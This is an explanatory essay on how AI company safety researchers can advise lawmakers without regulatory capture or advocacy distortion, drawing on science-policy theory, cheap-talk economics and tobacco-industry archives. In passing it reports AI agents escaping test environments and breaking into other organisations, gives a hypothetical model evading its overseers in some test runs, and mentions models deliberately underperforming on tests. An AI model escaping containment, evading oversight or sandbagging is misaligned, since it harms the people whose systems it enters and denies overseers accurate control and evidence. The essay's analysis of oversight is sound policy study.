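# How AI company safety researchers can advise governments without capture or advocacy distortion

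## Roles, channels and conflicts of interest

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These frontier developers employ safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail, cause harm or escape human control. Legislators and regulators who want to write rules for advanced AI ask these researchers for advice because the researchers know things about the models that outsiders cannot easily learn. But the researchers' pay, often partly in shares, comes from the companies that the rules would bind.

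Advice from company safety researchers can go wrong in two main ways. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shifts its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Advocacy distortion occurs when an adviser chooses or frames evidence to favour a policy and presents the result as neutral advice. The policy may be the employer's or the adviser's own, and an adviser can distort evidence with good intentions.

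### Why officials need company researchers, and how they hear from them

AI companies hold the models, the test results and the incident logs. Developers often keep proprietary control over key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international assessment of the science. Tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves afterwards, so an official who had every test score would still need someone to explain how far to trust it. Regulators therefore rely heavily on technical expertise that the firms they regulate are often best placed to produce (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026).

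Events in 2026 gave officials a concrete reason to care. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The victim of a break-in can find traces of it, but only the developer can say how often the model had tried something similar before and what the company changed afterwards.

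Company researchers reach officials through several channels:

- In public testimony, a researcher answers legislators' questions at a hearing, on the record.
- In a private briefing, the researcher talks to officials or their staff with no public record.
- In written comments, companies and individuals respond to a proposed rule, and a US agency must consider what they send before it issues the final version.
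- In drafting groups, researchers sit with officials, academics and others and help to write the text of a standard or code.
- On secondment, the employer lends the researcher to a government body for a fixed period.
- In open letters, researchers put their names to a public demand, sometimes against their employer's position.
- After resignation, a former employee can speak without instructions from the company, though a confidentiality agreement may still apply and the person may still own shares.

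Other people can read and answer public comments. Tran and colleagues could therefore collect 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and count what evidence each type of commenter supplied. Nobody can do that for private briefings, which may well become more common. In November 2026, 26 members of the US House of Representatives founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Smalley reports that it will gather AI developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers.

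### Pielke's four roles

An adviser can do quite different jobs through the same channel. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, sorted these jobs into four roles. Which roles are open to an expert depends partly on whether people agree on the values at stake and whether uncertainty is low.

Pielke gives the example of about fifty people in an auditorium. If a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, and facts about its path and speed will more or less settle what to do. If they must decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of new research will bring the two sides together. When people share values and uncertainty is low, an expert can be a pure scientist, who produces knowledge and stays out of the decision, or a science arbiter, who answers decision-makers' factual questions. When people dispute values or the facts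 are very uncertain, an expert who engages becomes either an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, or an honest broker, who tries to clarify or widen it. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows customers their options and leaves them to choose.

Each role suits a different kind of question about AI. A pure scientist might ask how a neural network stores a concept, and publish the answer for whoever wants it. A legislator might ask a science arbiter whether a particular model broke into a server without human help in a particular test. An issue advocate would take a yes-or-no question, such as whether Congress should require a licence before a company trains a model larger than any so far, and argue for one answer. An honest broker would take a broader question, such as what Congress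 could do about models that escape their test environments, and set out the options (incident reporting, outside testing, liability, limits on training, no new law) with the likely drawbacks of each.

Most open questions in AI policy are more like the abortion debate than like deciding whether to shelter from a tornado, because facts alone can't settle them. People disagree about how much economic growth they would give up for safety, and experts disagree about how capable the next models will be. A company researcher who expects to settle factual questions at a briefing will often find that the legislator soon wants to know what to do.

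Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy, but he condemns the stealth issue advocate, who advocates while posing as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. For example, a researcher does this by telling a committee that outside testing is "not technically ready" when the real objection is that the researcher or their employer does not want it.

The honest broker's role is hard for a company employee to fill. *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, describes the honest broker as having no stake or stated interest in the outcome, but someone who holds shares in a frontier developer has a stake. Pielke thinks it is very difficult for any single person to act as arbiter or broker in a heated dispute, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he recommends committees for both jobs. The International AI Safety Report takes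 this approach. It brings together the scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026*. But Pielke complains that even the most authoritative advisory bodies sometimes slide into advocacy.

### Jasanoff's objection

All of this depends on separating questions of fact from questions of value, and Sheila Jasanoff doubts that anyone can do so cleanly. Jasanoff is a leading scholar of regulatory science, the research on which agencies base their rules. *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her 2008 review of Pielke's book in American Scientist, argued that the line between tornado politics and abortion politics moves as knowledge grows. High-carbon habits once looked like lifestyle choices, but climate science has turned them into something a government might penalize. Values also enter well before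 the policy debate, when experts collect and codify information, so the public should be able to hold experts to account for that work too.

Jasanoff added that widening the range of options does not always help. In its 1984 report on embryo research, Britain's Warnock Commission recommended allowing regulated experiments up to 14 days and banning them after that. By narrowing the options, the experts made a conflict over values much less heated.

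Before a company tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities, someone decides which harms to look for, how many attempts the model gets and what success rate should cause alarm. A researcher who then tells a senator that the model "passed" is conveying those decisions along with the measurement. *Returning from the Brink*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls choosing the threshold at which a scientific claim counts as a fact for policy "a value-laden decision".

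Three years before Jasanoff's review, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, replied to two critics who wanted scientists and officials to discuss how provisional scientific advice is. They agreed that facts and values do not separate cleanly, but thought this insight had little practical use. Most natural scientists, they argued, have neither the time nor the incentive to study the sociology of knowledge, and might not like what they found. They thought political conflicts move when one side gains enough power to force its agenda on the other, or when somebody finds an option that both sides prefer to further fighting. They would rather give scientists workable roles based on what most people already believe about science than wait for those beliefs to change.

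The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Jasanoff also wants more honest brokers, but of *scientific* alternatives, and wants them to disclose the limits of their information and the extent of their uncertainty. This is probably the more useful advice for a company researcher, because many people in a capital city can list policy options, but very few know which of a developer's test results would change if someone ran the test differently.

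The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that no analyst could be non-partisan and proposed another approach, the "thoughtful partisan". *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) describes this as an analyst who admits that the work serves some interests and not others, stays honest with the data and tries to help opposing groups solve a shared problem. A company employee can do this without pretending to be independent of their employer. The weakness is that listeners have to trust that the analyst is thoughtful.

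### Conflict of interest, bias, capture and advocacy distortion

People often confuse these terms, so a charge of one can sound like a charge of another. Medicine, where doctors have long had financial ties to drug companies, has defined the first term carefully. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a researcher who advises a government, the primary interest is accurate advice to the public's representatives. A researcher who owns company shares and advises on a licensing rule has a conflict of interest even if the advice is entirely accurate, because the term describes the researcher's situation and implies nothing about their character.

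The committee argued that advisers should still be asked about their finances because the people who depend on advice usually cannot judge its merits, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Investigating advisers' motives does not work, because outsiders can seldom establish them and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. A legislator at a briefing about an unreleased model is in a worse position than most patients, who can at least ask for a second opinion.

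Bias is an actual skew in judgement. A researcher is biased if they read an ambiguous log as harmless when it comes from their employer's model but as alarming when it comes from a rival's, and they may not realise it. The committee cited social science research suggesting that small gifts may influence decisions and that people can be unaware of the influence.

Regulatory capture concerns rules rather than advisers. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as regulation that consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. A rule that happens to suit the industry does not qualify. Anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry acted deliberately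 and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Few cases meet that standard. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it. The distinction matters because people who allege capture often go on to demand that the government abandon the rule.

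Capture can happen through information, without bribes or job offers. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) described how parties can dominate an agency's decisions by supplying so much complex information that other groups no longer have the resources to take part. Tran and colleagues found little support in the AI comments for the idea that comments alone produce this kind of capture. At equal length, business commenters supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This is some reassurance about public comments, the most open channel, but it doesn't extend to closed channels.

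Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and social ties. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of that team, but the person worked for the bank regulator and replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that such feelings of loyalty decided a policy. It is easy to imagine the same feelings between a safety researcher and an official who trained in the same laboratory and worry about the same risks.

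Advocacy can distort advice even when every statement is true. Suppose a senator asks how often a model tries to evade its overseers, and the researcher knows that it did so in 3 runs out of 100. A researcher who wants a licensing law might describe the most frightening of the three in detail and never mention the other 97, leaving the senator with a false picture. A colleague who opposes the law could also mislead the senator by mentioning only the 97 runs in which the model made no attempt.

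### What a company researcher may want

The researcher who wanted the licensing law may have had no financial motive. The National Academies' committee counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to colleagues as secondary interests alongside money. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it is more corrupting than other interests.

A safety researcher at a frontier developer may have a salary to keep and shares whose value depends on the company's prospects. The job also gives access to unreleased models and the computing power to study them, which an outspoken employee could lose. Researchers feel loyal to their colleagues and often to a company whose stated mission they believe in. They also have research agendas, and someone who designs safety tests gains work and standing if the law makes tests compulsory. Many are afraid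 of the technology, which may be why they took the job.

These interests can push the same person towards opposite advice. Fear may lead a researcher to recommend strict rules, while worry about access may keep them silent. Owning shares can be a reason to want light rules, or costly ones that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist W. Kip Viscusi on American limits on cotton dust in the workplace. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and Viscusi argued that this was because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers away. Carpenter and Moss thought he had concluded this too quickly, since inertia or public support could also explain the firms' silence. Officials cannot assume that opposite interests cancel out, because a researcher might exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and play down those of their employer's own model, and both errors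 would strengthen the case for a law that mostly burdens rivals.

A researcher who has promised an employer secrecy and then learns of a danger to the public has two real duties that clash, and declaring shareholdings does not resolve the clash. The National Academies' committee called this kind of problem a conflict of obligation, and gave the example of a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease and may infect someone else.

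### Three tests of useful advice

Advice free of all these faults may still be useless. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how technical knowledge reaches decision-makers in fields such as water management, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and found that it must be salient, credible and legitimate. They explain these attributes by starting with one scientist and one decision-maker. The advice must then be salient, meaning relevant to a choice the decision-maker faces and in time for it. If a second scientist disagrees, the decision-maker will listen to the more credible of the two, the one whose claims seem to meet scientific standards. If there are more decision-makers with different concerns, the advice must also be legitimate, meaning that each of them believes the process behind it was fair and took their interests into account.

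The attributes depend on how the audience perceives the advice, and advice that falls below some minimum on any one of them tends to fail, however strong it is on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had little effect on the governments it was meant for because it answered questions they were not asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, developing countries began to question the process because it included too few of their scientists.

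A company researcher can usually provide salience, because they have seen the systems that the legislator worries about. Credibility is less certain. Cash and colleagues found that people who cannot check a claim judge it by who took part and which organization stands behind it, and discount it if they think that interests shaped the result. Legitimacy is the hardest of the three for a lone adviser to supply, because even a frank and accurate private briefing from one developer's employee gives rival companies, trade unions and the company's critics no say.

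The remedies can also conflict with each other. Working more closely with officials makes advice more relevant, but it can look like political interference in the science. Isolating researchers from officials protects the science but tends to produce answers to the wrong questions. Including critics makes the process fairer but may reframe the issue until it no longer matches the decision officials face. Boundary organizations, which are accountable to both scientists and politicians, exist largely to manage these trade-offs, whereas a researcher meeting a senator alone has to manage them during the conversation.

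## What economic models say about biased advice

A researcher advising a senator in private can say almost anything, and the senator usually has no way to check it before the vote. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. Cheap talk can still be useful, because two people whose aims differ only a little both gain when some information gets through. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how the amount of information depends on how far apart their aims are.

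### Advice that officials cannot check

In their model, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and an official does not. In AI policy, the state could stand for how strict a rule the facts justify, from 0 (no new law) to 1 (a ban on training more capable models). In the simplest version, every value is equally likely. The adviser sends a message, and the official then picks a policy on the same scale. The official wants the policy to match the state, and the official's loss is the square of the gap between them, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The adviser wants a policy higher than the state by a fixed amount, b, and the adviser's loss is the square of the gap between the policy and that higher point. Both of them know b.

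Suppose b is 0.05, which might describe a frightened researcher who wants every rule slightly stricter than a fully informed official would choose. If the official believed every figure, a researcher who knew that the state was 0.50 would report 0.55. The official can foresee this and subtract 0.05, so the researcher would report 0.60, and so on. Exact figures therefore lose their meaning. Rough statements such as "low" or "high" can still be informative because they don't let the researcher exaggerate by a little. A researcher who wants a slightly stricter rule has to choose between a message that leads to a slightly lax rule and a message that leads to a far too strict one.

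*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides (Sobel 2007), gives a short proof that the adviser's messages can lead to only a limited number of different policies. For any two policies that the official might adopt after hearing the adviser, there is a state at which the adviser is indifferent between them. The adviser's favourite policy at that state lies between the two. The official's favourite also lies between them, because the official adopts the lower policy only in lower states and the higher policy only in higher ones. The two favourites are b apart, so the two policies are at least b apart, and only a limited number of such policies fit between 0 and 1.

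In practice the number is much smaller than that. Each message tells the official that the state lies in some interval, and the official picks the midpoint. Let the lower of two neighbouring intervals have width w and the upper have width v. An adviser whose state falls exactly on the boundary between them must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise the boundary would move. The adviser's favourite policy is b above the boundary, so it lies w/2 + b from the lower midpoint and v/2 − b from the upper one. Setting these distances equal gives v = w + 4b, so each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. Wolitzky (2024) derives this rule in the same way in *Lecture 4*, a graduate lecture at MIT.

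With b at 0.05, each interval is 0.2 wider than the last. Three intervals fill the scale, with widths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut-offs are near 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals do not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. The official adopts a policy of about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, and the average squared miss is about 0.016. Without advice, the official would choose 0.5 every time, with an average squared miss of about 0.083.

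At b = 0.25 even two intervals do not fit, since the upper one would need to be one unit wider than the lower. At that value and above, the official learns nothing, although the adviser knows everything. The table gives the results for several values of b, and its last column shows how an official would do by adopting the adviser's favourite policy.

| Bias b | Most messages that can matter | Average squared miss, wary official | Average squared miss, official who does what the adviser wants |
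|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The trusting official does better than the wary one until the adviser's bias, b, reaches about 0.29. Wouter Dessein made the general point in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that handing the decision to the adviser beats listening warily when the bias is small compared with the listener's ignorance. This seems to support letting company researchers write the rules.

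But the two officials err in different ways. The wary official's three policies, weighted by how often each comes up, average 0.5, which is also the average state. Some rules are too strict and others too lax, so the errors cancel out over many decisions. The trusting official's rules are always too strict by 0.05, and would always be too lax if the adviser leaned the other way. Carpenter and Moss define capture by this kind of consistent shift away from the public interest, and it can occur even where the public loses less overall than it would with a wary official. Squared error doesn't measure who bears the errors, and if they all go one way, the same people bear them each time. The trusting official also relies on b being small, and an adviser with a large bias would want it to be mistaken for a small one.

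Because the intervals widen, an adviser who wants strict rules can be fairly precise when the facts call for lenient ones, but is vague when the facts are alarming. The reverse is true of an adviser who wants lenient rules, as a company employee might, so the employee's warnings can be more detailed than their reassurances.

The official's suspicion hurts the adviser too. Wolitzky shows that in this version of the model, the adviser's expected loss equals the official's plus b², so before the adviser learns the facts, both prefer the arrangement in which the official learns more. Company researchers thus have a selfish reason to accept checks that make them easier to believe.

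The model does not guarantee that the adviser and the official will reach the best arrangement available. If the official ignores every message, the adviser has no reason to make messages informative, and the official then has no reason to start listening. Economists call this outcome babbling, and Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, notes that it is possible even when the two people want exactly the same thing.

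The model also treats policy as a single scale. When there are several issues, an adviser can sometimes give credible advice by comparing them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied experts who want the same action whatever the facts, such as a salesperson who wants the customer to buy. In Wolitzky's version of the example, a seller with two products gains nothing by praising both, but a buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. A researcher whose employer opposes all new rules might likewise be believed on whether cyberattacks or biological weapons are the more urgent danger, but only if the employer does not care which one Congress tackles. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a slight preference between the options could determine the message.

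### Evidence that officials can check

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of direct communication into two families. In cheap talk models, an adviser can say anything. In models of verifiable disclosure, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began separately in 1981, an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. The log of a test that a government expert can rerun is closer to verifiable disclosure.

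Suppose each developer has a danger score for its model, from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Officials can check any score that a developer publishes, and every developer wants to look safe. If officials assumed that silent developers had an average score of 50, every developer with a score below 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 75, so those with scores below 75 would publish too. The next average would be 87.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer with the worst possible score had nothing to gain by publishing. Officials can therefore assume that a silent developer has the worst score, so they learn every score without any law requiring disclosure.

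The argument depends on what the evidence can prove. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove a certain level of skill by playing well but cannot prove a lack of skill by playing badly, since the bad performance may be deliberate. The same is true of tests of AI models. Writing a working cyberattack in a test proves that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions or that the model deliberately underperformed.

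In Sobel's slides, an adviser who wants a high policy ends up revealing everything they know if they can prove that the state is at least as high as it really is. Being able to prove only that the state is no higher than it really is adds no new way to communicate. A researcher who wants strict rules can therefore offer the useful kind of proof by demonstrating a dangerous capability. If a worried researcher is free to show one and doesn't, officials may reasonably suspect that the researcher hasn't found one. A company that wants lenient rules would need to prove that its model can do nothing worse than the tests found, which tests can rarely prove.

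Unravelling also stops when officials cannot tell whether the evidence exists. Ronald Dye made this argument about company managers and investors in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In the danger-score example, suppose that each developer has a three-in-four chance of having run the test and that nobody can prove not having run it. Developers now publish scores below about 67 and hide the rest. Out of 100 developers, 25 ran no test, 50 publish and 25 hide a bad score. The untested models have an average danger of 50 and the hidden results an average of 83. Officials therefore treat silence as a score of 67, and a developer with a worse score does better by keeping quiet. Even if officials are 99 per cent sure that a developer ran the test, it can still gain by hiding any score above 91.

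Suppose a legislator asks a company researcher whether an unreleased model has ever tried to escape its test environment, and is told that internal tests are confidential. The researcher would say the same whether the results were alarming, reassuring or nonexistent. A list of the tests the company has run would remove much of the doubt without revealing any results. For the same reason, a law requiring developers to register dangerous-capability tests before running them could bring out more evidence than asking developers to be candid, because everyone would then know which tests a developer was declining to discuss.

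Developers can also have honest reasons for secrecy. Detailed results on biological weapons could help someone build one, but if officials accept that explanation from developers with good results, they must accept it from those with bad ones. Officials also have to infer bad results from silence, and people in laboratory experiments often fail to make that inference. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this problem in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They found that competition between informed parties does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision-maker, but can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to disclose what the other would rather hide.

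### What a second adviser adds

Opposing biases among advisers also matter when officials cannot verify the advice. Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts who both know the relevant facts and speak in turn. Consulting both always helps the official if their biases are opposed, but if they lean the same way, the official does no better than by consulting only the less biased one.

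If the first expert wants a policy 0.05 too high and the second wants one 0.10 too high, the second has no reason to object when the first exaggerates a little. A second expert who wants a lower policy has a reason to object, and the first, expecting this, exaggerates less. A single round of statements still doesn't reveal everything the experts know, but Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may do so.

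Other models get the full truth from two advisers more simply, but less plausibly. Wolitzky describes one in which both advisers announce the state at the same time. If they agree, the official believes them. If they disagree, the official adopts a policy so extreme that both hate it, so neither dares to lie alone. But no senator would ban a technology because two witnesses gave different numbers, and honest experts reading the same test logs often differ. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, kept only the outcomes that survive some noise in what the advisers observe. In those outcomes, full revelation is impossible, and the official again learns only which interval the state falls in. The official still does best with advisers whose biases are small and opposite.

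Political scientists have used similar models to explain how legislatures treat their committees. In the late 1980s, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued that a legislature's promise to vote on a committee's bill without amending it can reward committee members for gathering and sharing information. In a 1989 paper, they applied the idea to committees whose members lean in opposite directions. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), also by Krishna and Morgan, revised their results. A mixed committee can pass on everything it knows even when the legislature remains free to amend, whereas a like-minded committee falls short of this under every rule. The laboratory test in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) supports the general approach. Two committee members with known biases advised a third player acting as the legislature, and decisions improved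 despite the biases.

For a hearing on AI, this suggests that a second researcher from another frontier developer may add less than a critic would. Rival companies may both dislike licensing but disagree sharply over a rule that burdens only one of them, so whether two witnesses count as opposed depends on the question. In these models, though, both advisers know the relevant facts. A university critic who has never seen the unreleased model can challenge the researcher's reasoning but would not know if the researcher had left out a test. An opposing witness is therefore much more useful if they have access to the same evidence.

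### When officials do not know which way the adviser leans

Officials often cannot tell what b is, or even whether it is positive or negative. Some critics accuse company safety researchers of exaggerating dangers to make the product sound powerful or to bring in rules that small rivals cannot afford. Others accuse the same researchers of playing down risks to protect the company.

John Morgan and Phillip Stocken studied a simpler case in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (2003), where investors do not know whether a stock analyst wants to inform them or to push up the price. Any such doubt prevents the analyst from credibly sharing everything they know, and analysts end up using broad grades like "buy" and "hold" even though no rule requires them. Under some conditions, an honest analyst can credibly deliver bad news about a company but never good news, because a dishonest analyst would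 also deliver good news. Similarly, if officials suspect a safety researcher only of protecting the employer, they can believe the researcher's warnings much more readily than any reassurances.

Morgan and Stocken's investors know which way a biased analyst would lean. Doubt about the direction can instead make advice more useful. Suppose that, on the scale from 0 to 1, an adviser leans by 0.05 and is equally likely to lean up or down. A report of 0.60 might come from an adviser who knows that the state is 0.55 and wants a stricter rule, or from one who knows that it is 0.65 and wants a laxer one. The official's best guess is 0.60, so the official takes the report at face value, and neither kind of adviser has a reason to exaggerate further. The average squared miss is about 0.002, far below the 0.016 for an official who knows the direction. Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász concluded in *When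 Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (2008) that forcing advisers to reveal their bias can leave both them and the people they advise worse off. Chung and Harbaugh tested a different model in an experiment and concluded that transparency about an expert's incentives can improve communication but need not produce unbiased advice.

Relying on this for AI policy would be rash, because it works only if the two suspicions balance. An official who thinks hype more likely than complacency will discount every warning, restarting the cycle of exaggeration and discounting. Legislators can also choose whichever suspicion suits them. One who dislikes regulation can attribute a warning to hype, while a colleague who favours it can attribute a reassurance to the company's wish to protect its share price, so the same testimony can push them further apart.

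Concern for reputation can also distort advice. A researcher who expects to be invited back may soften a true and alarming finding to avoid looking like an alarmist. Unbiased researchers have the most to lose from that label, so officials would hear less from the people whose advice they most need.

### Theories of capture

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an official who allows for the adviser's bias makes less precise policy, but the policy does not consistently lean towards what the adviser wants. Theories of capture try to explain why real officials do not allow for this bias, or do not want to.

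George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why regulation tends to favor the regulated industry, without assuming that anyone gives misleading advice. Industries want things that only the state can provide, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors and control over prices, and politicians want votes and money. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit". Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this line in arguing against special laws for new technologies. The industry usually wins because a few firms with a lot at stake organize more easily than millions of people who each lose a little, a point Dickinson takes from Mancur Olson.

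Stigler's evidence was patterns across many laws. For instance, American states where farmers owned more trucks tended to allow heavier trucks on their roads. Such patterns cannot show how any one rule came about. A law requiring tests that the largest AI developers already run may have passed because it suited those developers or because voters wanted it. Stigler's account also fits poorly with what Daniel Carpenter has called corrosive capture, in which companies work to keep rules away.

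Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole returned to the role of information in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress sets the terms for a regulated firm without knowing the firm's costs, and a low-cost firm earns more if Congress thinks its costs are high. An agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It can hide that proof but cannot forge any, and the firm may reward the agency for hiding it, perhaps with the promise of a job. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting what it finds, or by choosing terms under which the firm gains less from keeping its costs secret.

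A government tester who finds a dangerous capability and hopes to work for the developer later is in much the same position as that agency. The model suggests attaching graded consequences to test results, because a company will try harder to hide a finding that would stop a product's release than one that would require a repair. Laffont and Tirole assume that everyone acts rationally, that the firm and the agency can make a private deal and stick to it, and that Congress serves the public. Their model can't be used to identify which agencies are hiding evidence, because from outside those agencies look the same as ones that never found any, which is also the problem in Dye's model.

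In her theory of information capture, Wendy Wagner questioned an assumption behind unravelling, that officials can read whatever people send them without spending time or effort. She blamed administrative law for much of the overload. A court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious comment, so the agency has to deal with everything, and nothing discourages a company from sending more. Every document may be accurate, but officials may still miss the important one among hundreds of pages. A large file doesn't show that its size changed the rule, however. The agency may have found the important document, or may have made the same decision for other reasons.

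Cultural capture, as James Kwak describes it, affects how much officials trust the speaker. In terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, officials who see a researcher as one of their own act as if the researcher's bias, b, were zero. If b is in fact 0.05, they act like the trusting official in the earlier example, and their rules all lean the same way even though nobody has lied. But officials may also agree with a researcher because the researcher is right, which looks the same from outside as deferring to a friend. Comparing how the same officials treat similar claims from people they know and people they don't would help to separate the two, though few agencies keep the necessary records.

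These theories explain how capture could happen, but proving that it did, by Carpenter and Moss's standard, is harder. Suppose a committee's first draft requires outside testing of every powerful model, and after briefings by company researchers the final version exempts models that companies use only internally. An accuser could cite the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment, to argue that the exemption harms the public. Linking the change to the industry would require documents, such as emails from the company asking for the exemption or committee notes that adopt the company's wording. The committee might reply that it added the exemption because it had no inspectors to send into private laboratories.

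Even if the accuser can show all this, one exemption is weak evidence of a lasting bias, because wary officials with poor information also make mistakes in the industry's favour. A run of errors in the same direction would be much harder to explain as honest mistakes. The standard also misses some cases because it requires the industry's own intent and action, and friendship between researchers and officials may bias a rule without any company having planned it. Relaxing the requirement would catch such cases, but it would also let critics allege capture in almost any rule that a company likes.

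Whether capture has occurred and how to respond to it are separate questions. Dickinson counts the risk of capture among the reasons for legislators to leave new technology to courts and general law. But if the law still made developers test the models they release despite the exemption, this would probably be weak capture, and the remedy would be to remove the exemption and keep the law.

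## What company archives show about tobacco and oil industry scientists

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires evidence that an industry acted deliberately, which usually has to come from internal documents. Such documents seldom become public, and the tobacco industry is the main exception. Whistleblowers leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in the 1990s, and a 1998 settlement with 46 American states released millions more documents from across the industry. Oil company records have come out less completely, through journalists, public archives and the companies themselves. Both sets of records cover scientists who worked between an industry and a government, and the lawyers and executives who decided what happened to their findings.

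### The "Frank Statement"

By the end of 1953, newspapers were reporting mouse experiments that linked cigarettes to cancer. On 4 January 1954, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations replied with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 American newspapers. Its text survives in *TIRC Announced*, a document in the industry's archives. The companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board with no interest in the industry. The body they set up for this research later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

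Memos from their public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, describe a different aim. In one, the firm advised that the underlying purpose should be "reassurance of the public", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientist Defends Tobacco Research Group* (1994). It wanted the word "research" in the committee's name and advisers "whose integrity is beyond question". Such a plan works best with honest scientists, so their honesty was not evidence that the Council was independent.

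In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the government's fraud case against the tobacco industry, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found, as the companies had claimed, that scientists had no consensus on whether smoking caused disease until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before then, while publicly denying any link.

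### Two routes to the Council's money

Most of the Council's money went out as ordinary grants. Its Scientific Advisory Board rated each application and advised the Council's scientific director, who decided what to fund. Harmon McAllister, who held that post in the 1990s, described this system in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, written testimony for the companies in Kessler's court. In 1984, for example, the Council gave $120,000 to Harold Varmus, a future Nobel Prize winner, to study how certain genes contribute to cancer. A board member from the government's National Cancer Institute had given the application top marks for merit and relevance.

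From about 1966, the Council also paid for "special projects". According to a handwritten procedure in its files, someone brought a proposal to the Council, and the scientific director appraised it. The person who brought it then needed approval from the tobacco companies' chief lawyers. The researcher applied for the money only after the lawyers had approved. The advisory board had no part in this process. The figures below come from McAllister's testimony.

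| | Ordinary grants | Special projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,335 | 120 |
| Researchers | about 1,190 | 69 |
| Money | about $317 million, including research contracts | about $18 million |
| Who decided | Scientific director, on the advisory board's advice | Scientific director, then the companies' lawyers |
| In the annual reports | Yes | No |

McAllister argued that the two programmes were completely separate and that the special projects had no effect on the grants. Even if that was true, the companies could use the respectable grant programme to vouch for the Council while their lawyers used the small special projects programme to find allies. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of the Brown & Williamson papers, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. The Council's procedure included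 a scientist's appraisal, so merit probably did play a small role.

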